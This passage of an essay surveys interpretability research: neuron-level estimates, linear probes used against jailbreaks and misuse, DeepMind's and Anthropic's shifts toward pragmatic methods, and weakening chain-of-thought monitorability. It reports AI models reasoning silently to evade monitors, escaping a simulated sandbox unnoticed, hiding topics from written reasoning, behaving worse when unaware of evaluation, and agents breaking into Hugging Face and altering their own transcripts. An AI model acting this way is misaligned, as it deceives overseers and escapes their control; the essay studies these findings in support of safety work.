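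He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes part of the change to better tools and newer models, and part to a pattern he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's function expands in small steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result would think these functions were unrelated.

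Cammarata warns against taking the 90% figure too literally. It comes from preliminary audits and depends on how many weak activations a researcher counts and on what qualifies as one job. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Readable descriptions are also limited evidence on their own, since Heap and colleagues found SAE features in random networks that scored about as well as those in trained ones. A stronger test would use a neuron's description to predict how changing the neuron would affect the output.

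The essay drew both enthusiasm and scepticism. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports three critical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and says it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Nanda finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall situation.

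Hilton's and Cammarata's figures may differ because they measure different things. A researcher could identify the main function of nine neurons in ten and still understand very little of how they work together. In the study of harmful framing, labels for refusal and harm detection were a starting point, and the explanation came from how the two interacted inside particular attention heads. Cammarata accepts that researchers don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter. If he is right about single neurons, researchers would still have to trace circuits, but they could do so in the model itself, without error nodes from an imperfect copy. He and his colleagues plan to publish technical results on language models, which should make his estimate easier to test.

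## What laboratories use and how researchers judge the two

AI companies have had several years to try both kinds of method on their own models, and the methods they kept using are some evidence of what works. This evidence is indirect, because companies also consider cost, speed and the skills their staff already have. The opinions of researchers who have worked with the methods are also indirect evidence, and they depend on what each researcher is trying to achieve.

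### Probes in production

Linear probes are the clearest case of adoption. Google uses probes to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes the research behind them, which focused on requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a jailbreak defence that combines linear probes with classifiers that read the text.

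Linear probes are appealing largely because they need little computation. If a model's activations have 10,000 numbers, a probe needs about 10,000 multiplications per token, and the model has already computed the activation. A separate monitor with 10 billion parameters needs about 10 billion multiplications per token, a million times as many. Because a probe needs so little computation, a company can run one on every conversation.

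A probe alone would be a poor way to decide which requests to block, because harmful requests are rare. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a probe that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. If a company blocked everything flagged, about 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless. A text-reading monitor that checks only the flagged requests reads about 1% of the traffic and can clear most of the false alarms, but it can't catch the five harmful requests that the probe missed.

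Google's researchers found that pairing probes with a language model prompted to judge the text gave the best accuracy while using little compute. Anthropic reports that its combined system used about a fortieth of the compute of the text classifier it started from, and refused only 0.05% of real traffic. The probes were one of several changes, so they don't account for the whole reduction in compute.

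Both companies could name what they were looking for and collect examples of it, and probes did best under those conditions in the detection trials. Neither company needed to explain how its model recognises a harmful request. Their use of probes confirms the trial results on real traffic, but it doesn't show how companies would find a problem that nobody has named.

### Evidence before release

Companies also use interpretability when they assess a new model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that, in the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0% in Anthropic's ordinary tests and roughly 8% after researchers subtracted the vector for evaluation awareness. The subtraction only partly solved the problem, so 8% may not be the true rate either. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did no better at this than the simple vector,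 although researchers had hoped SAEs would supply cleaner directions.

In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took leads from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and checked them with other methods, including an attribution graph for the rigged calculator. This division of labour is sensible because an NLA produces many leads, some of them false, while an attribution graph takes more work but can test a specific claim about what drove an answer.

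A safety case for a whole model rests on much more than interpretability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It supports this in four ways:

- experience with earlier Anthropic models;
- experience with training processes that researchers deliberately designed to be adversarial;
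- an examination of the particular training these models went through;
- an assessment of the models' alignment.

The first three concern the models' history, and tools for reading a finished model are mainly relevant to the fourth. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. If it is, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence, and the company has a greater need for tools like the steering vector.

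### Google DeepMind changes course

On 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had given up complete reverse engineering as its goal. They now start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and choose a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that stands in for that problem. They then try any method that might work, starting with the simplest: prompting, steering, probing, prefill attacks and reading the chain of thought. They say that this is no longer mechanistic interpretability and that the label doesn't matter.

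Their main example is their own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. They measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with a given number of features. Accuracy improved, but nobody could say how much a smaller error mattered, or how small it had to be for an SAE to be useful. They learned far more from practical tasks, such as the trial in which SAE probes did worse than a linear probe on unfamiliar data. They think that without such tasks they would have struggled to reach any confident conclusion about SAEs.

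They also argue that the field's useful results so far came from very incomplete understanding, while near-complete reverse engineering still looks far away. Time matters to them too, because they think AI with general human-level abilities may arrive fairly soon and that the first dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models. Someone who expected to have thirty years could accept all their evidence about SAEs and still choose reverse engineering.

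The team sees more value in mechanistic work than the announcement might suggest. It still considers SAEs powerful for finding things nobody was looking for, such as a model's internal signals for whether it knows facts about a person or place, and it remains interested in SAE research that aims to win auditing games. It recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool for researchers who already have transcoders for a model. It also says it would welcome a complicated method from ambitious reverse engineering if the method verifiably worked.

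It is much less favorable to small models. It excludes toy networks, GPT-2 small and models with planted flaws from its list of generally promising places to explore, because their quirks may not carry over to leading models. Projects on them need an especially convincing link to a real problem. Most of the circuit research on GPT-2 small would have had difficulty meeting this standard.

### Curiosity and proxy tasks

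The announcement drew a long argument in its comments. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and then working only on plans likely to produce results within ten years. He saw the change as part of a wider retreat from trying to solve alignment to reducing risk a little at a time, and wrote that "everyone sure seems to have given up". He conceded that this kind of interpretability was more principled than the other work he had in mind.

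One commenter replied that most progress comes from small steps, and that many people believe small steps can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries people. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, and that deep learning took off when the field set that aside to pursue measurable scores.

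The DeepMind team accepts that undirected science may well produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should do it, though its own members disagree about how much to do. But it expects researchers to do too much of it, because they enjoy it. It advises them to explore freely for a fixed period, which the team tries to keep to two weeks, and then show that the findings help with some measurable task. If the findings don't help, a researcher may extend the period once.

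Nobody has a list of the people who followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing, so the successes of Newton and Darwin can't show how often that approach works. The two-week rule still has a real drawback. The analysis of modular addition, on a network of no practical use, took several teams more than a year, and theoretical work like ARC's would also struggle to meet such a deadline.

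Proxy tasks can also mislead, as the team acknowledges. Suppose a benchmark for lie detectors contains 100 lies, and in 95 of them the model first writes something like "I should lie now". A detector that only looks for such admissions scores 95% but would miss every lie from a model that plans its deception silently. The team recommends that researchers keep looking for flaws in their own tasks and replace any that stop tracking the real goal. This is good practice, but it depends on someone noticing when a task has stopped tracking the goal, and the goal usually concerns future models that nobody can test yet.

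*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post by yogesh, goes further. It argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric, and warns that a tool that describes activations in words can invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. The warning is fair, since NLA text does contain false statements. But the choice is less clear-cut than the post suggests, because a proxy task can test understanding, as when researchers use an explanation to predict the result of an experiment and then run the experiment. The SAE researchers of 2024 also already had a metric, reconstruction error, which was further from anyone's real goal than a detection task is.

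Hendrycks, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, said the outcome was entirely foreseeable and blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Olah. His scepticism about full reverse engineering has held up well so far, but the field may still have needed to build SAEs to learn what they are good for.

### Anthropic changes course

Anthropic's interpretability team had been the best-known group pursuing the ambitious programme. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

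Lindsey gives practical reasons. Models have become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read the text may miss more. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why and explain it to the public. Investigators often want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which part of its situation led to the decision. Anthropic also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

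The team therefore concentrates on catching misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. According to a Chinese summary of the update, 新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), the team looks for causes by changing the context, sampling repeatedly, analysing activations and trying to locate the components involved. Only the last of these is strictly mechanistic, and AI research agents have made some early progress with it. The summary also reports that Anthropic doesn't yet consider white-box monitoring reliable enough to be a main line of defence, although it can already catch some things that other monitoring misses.

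The team also still does basic science on how models think and how they generalise from training. It now studies these questions at several levels of abstraction instead of insisting on the smallest parts. The Jacobian lens is an example of this work.

Research on individual components continues elsewhere in the company. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested whether ordinary neurons could do the work of trained tools. Each neuron in an MLP layer adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream:

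contribution = a · v

A neuron's vector v is fixed, and the input determines its activation a. The neuron is therefore both a detector and a steering vector, and once researchers have worked out what it responds to, they can use it without labelled examples or a second network. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by looking at the passages that activated them most, automatically generated descriptions of them, and the words they promote.

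On open models, these neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as using trained methods. The researchers also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its original version, and the differences helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. They then tested "unlearning" methods, which are meant to train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, and most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

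The unlearning result is the most interesting for the comparison because a model that has forgotten something and one that merely withholds it can give the same test answers, and a company needs to know which it has. Examining the neurons helped show how the model withheld information. For detection alone, methods using labeled data still performed better, as they had against SAEs.

The two teams' doubts about the ambitious programme count for more than an outsider's, because both had invested years in it and had good reason to defend it. But their doubts are not independent, since Lindsey and several of his colleagues commented on a draft of the DeepMind post, which takes his team's work on Sonnet 4.5 as its opening example and has a section on how he works. The teams differ on method even where they agree on direction. Lindsey likes to explore a strange behaviour with every tool available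 and finds measurable tasks useful mainly as a check at the end.

DeepMind's team supports its position with comparisons in which the simpler method performed better. Lindsey's update mostly describes problems that have become urgent. That is a reason to work on those problems, but it is little evidence of which tool will solve them.

### Reasoning that models do not write down

Until recently, a company could often learn what a model was planning by reading its chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other organisations called this a unique opportunity. They recommended investing in such monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warned that it was imperfect and might be fragile.

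AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports AISI's measurements of how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions,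 so the result doesn't show how often models do it in ordinary use.

In another test, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This pre-release version had its safeguards turned off but still refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

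OpenAI has reported that Astra's chain of thought is less informative to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) made the same point when Astra came out in September. The model's design may be part of the cause. *Astra is hard to monitor* explains that Astra makes limited use of recurrent depth, running an activation through the same layers more than once before producing a token. This gives it more room to reason without writing the reasoning down. OpenAI believes the damage so far is minimal.

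A more general cause would be harder to avoid. Models may get better at reasoning silently because companies improve pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Companies want better pretraining anyway, so in that case they would also get more silent reasoning unless they found a way to separate the two.

Written records can also be false. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and found that the agents had made small changes to roughly 7% of those the investigators evaluated. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that neither the investigators' report nor OpenAI's own mentions anyone reading the model's activations.

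All this strengthens the case for looking inside models, but it does much less to show that the methods have to be mechanistic. When a model solves a 40-minute problem without writing anything, its intermediate results must exist somewhere in its activations, and a probe, an NLA or the Jacobian lens may be able to read them. The "white-box monitoring" that Lindsey calls for covers every method that inspects activations. A probe takes much less work to use than a graph that a researcher has to interpret by hand, which is a large advantage when monitoring millions of conversations.

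Silent reasoning makes probes in particular harder to train and check. To train a probe for hidden plans, a researcher needs examples in which a model definitely has such a plan, and written reasoning has been one of the easiest places to find them. When models write out less of their reasoning, these labeled examples become scarcer. Tools that need no labels should then be more useful. These include SAEs and single neurons, but also NLAs and the Jacobian lens, which are not mechanistic. The investigations provide a stronger argument for circuits, because their aim is to learn why a model acted as it did, and a list of the concepts active at the time often doesn't reveal the cause.

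### Opinion among researchers

Nobody seems to have published a poll asking alignment researchers to rank mechanistic methods against shallower ones, and the closest substitutes measure something else.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on interviews that AISI researchers held with 25 experts from AI companies, government, academia and non-profit organisations to assess how auditing, monitoring and incident investigation are likely to change. The interviews don't measure support for particular interpretability methods, since an expert can be very worried about losing written reasoning without having any view on circuits.

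The University of Oxford's *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer* describes a literature review of mechanistic interpretability by Fazl Barez, Tung-Yu Wu and others, which was in the news in November 2026. They propose judging an explanation by whether it is accurate, complete, consistent, testable and easy to understand. They also stress that understanding how a model works does not by itself make it safe.

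Headcounts roughly show what researchers choose to work on. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a catalogue of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on reverse engineering. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability. By these estimates, reverse engineering had about 1.7 to 6.7 times as many people.

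These estimates do not show a clear majority for mechanistic methods, because the categories overlap. Lindsey and Nanda, for instance, have work listed under both. The pragmatic category also leaves out many people who train probes or study written reasoning under other names, and the estimates predate Anthropic's announcement. People also choose research topics for reasons besides expected usefulness, including training, funding and enjoyment. The DeepMind team complains that the more satisfying work attracts too many people.

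Some researchers have become more optimistic and others less. Nanda, who helped to found mechanistic interpretability, described its most ambitious version as probably dead in an interview with Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. Cammarata, another early contributor, now thinks the outlook may be far better than he had feared. They disagree partly about what counts as success. Nanda means understanding a model deeply and reliably enough to trust it, while Cammarata's evidence so far mainly concerns whether people can understand its parts.
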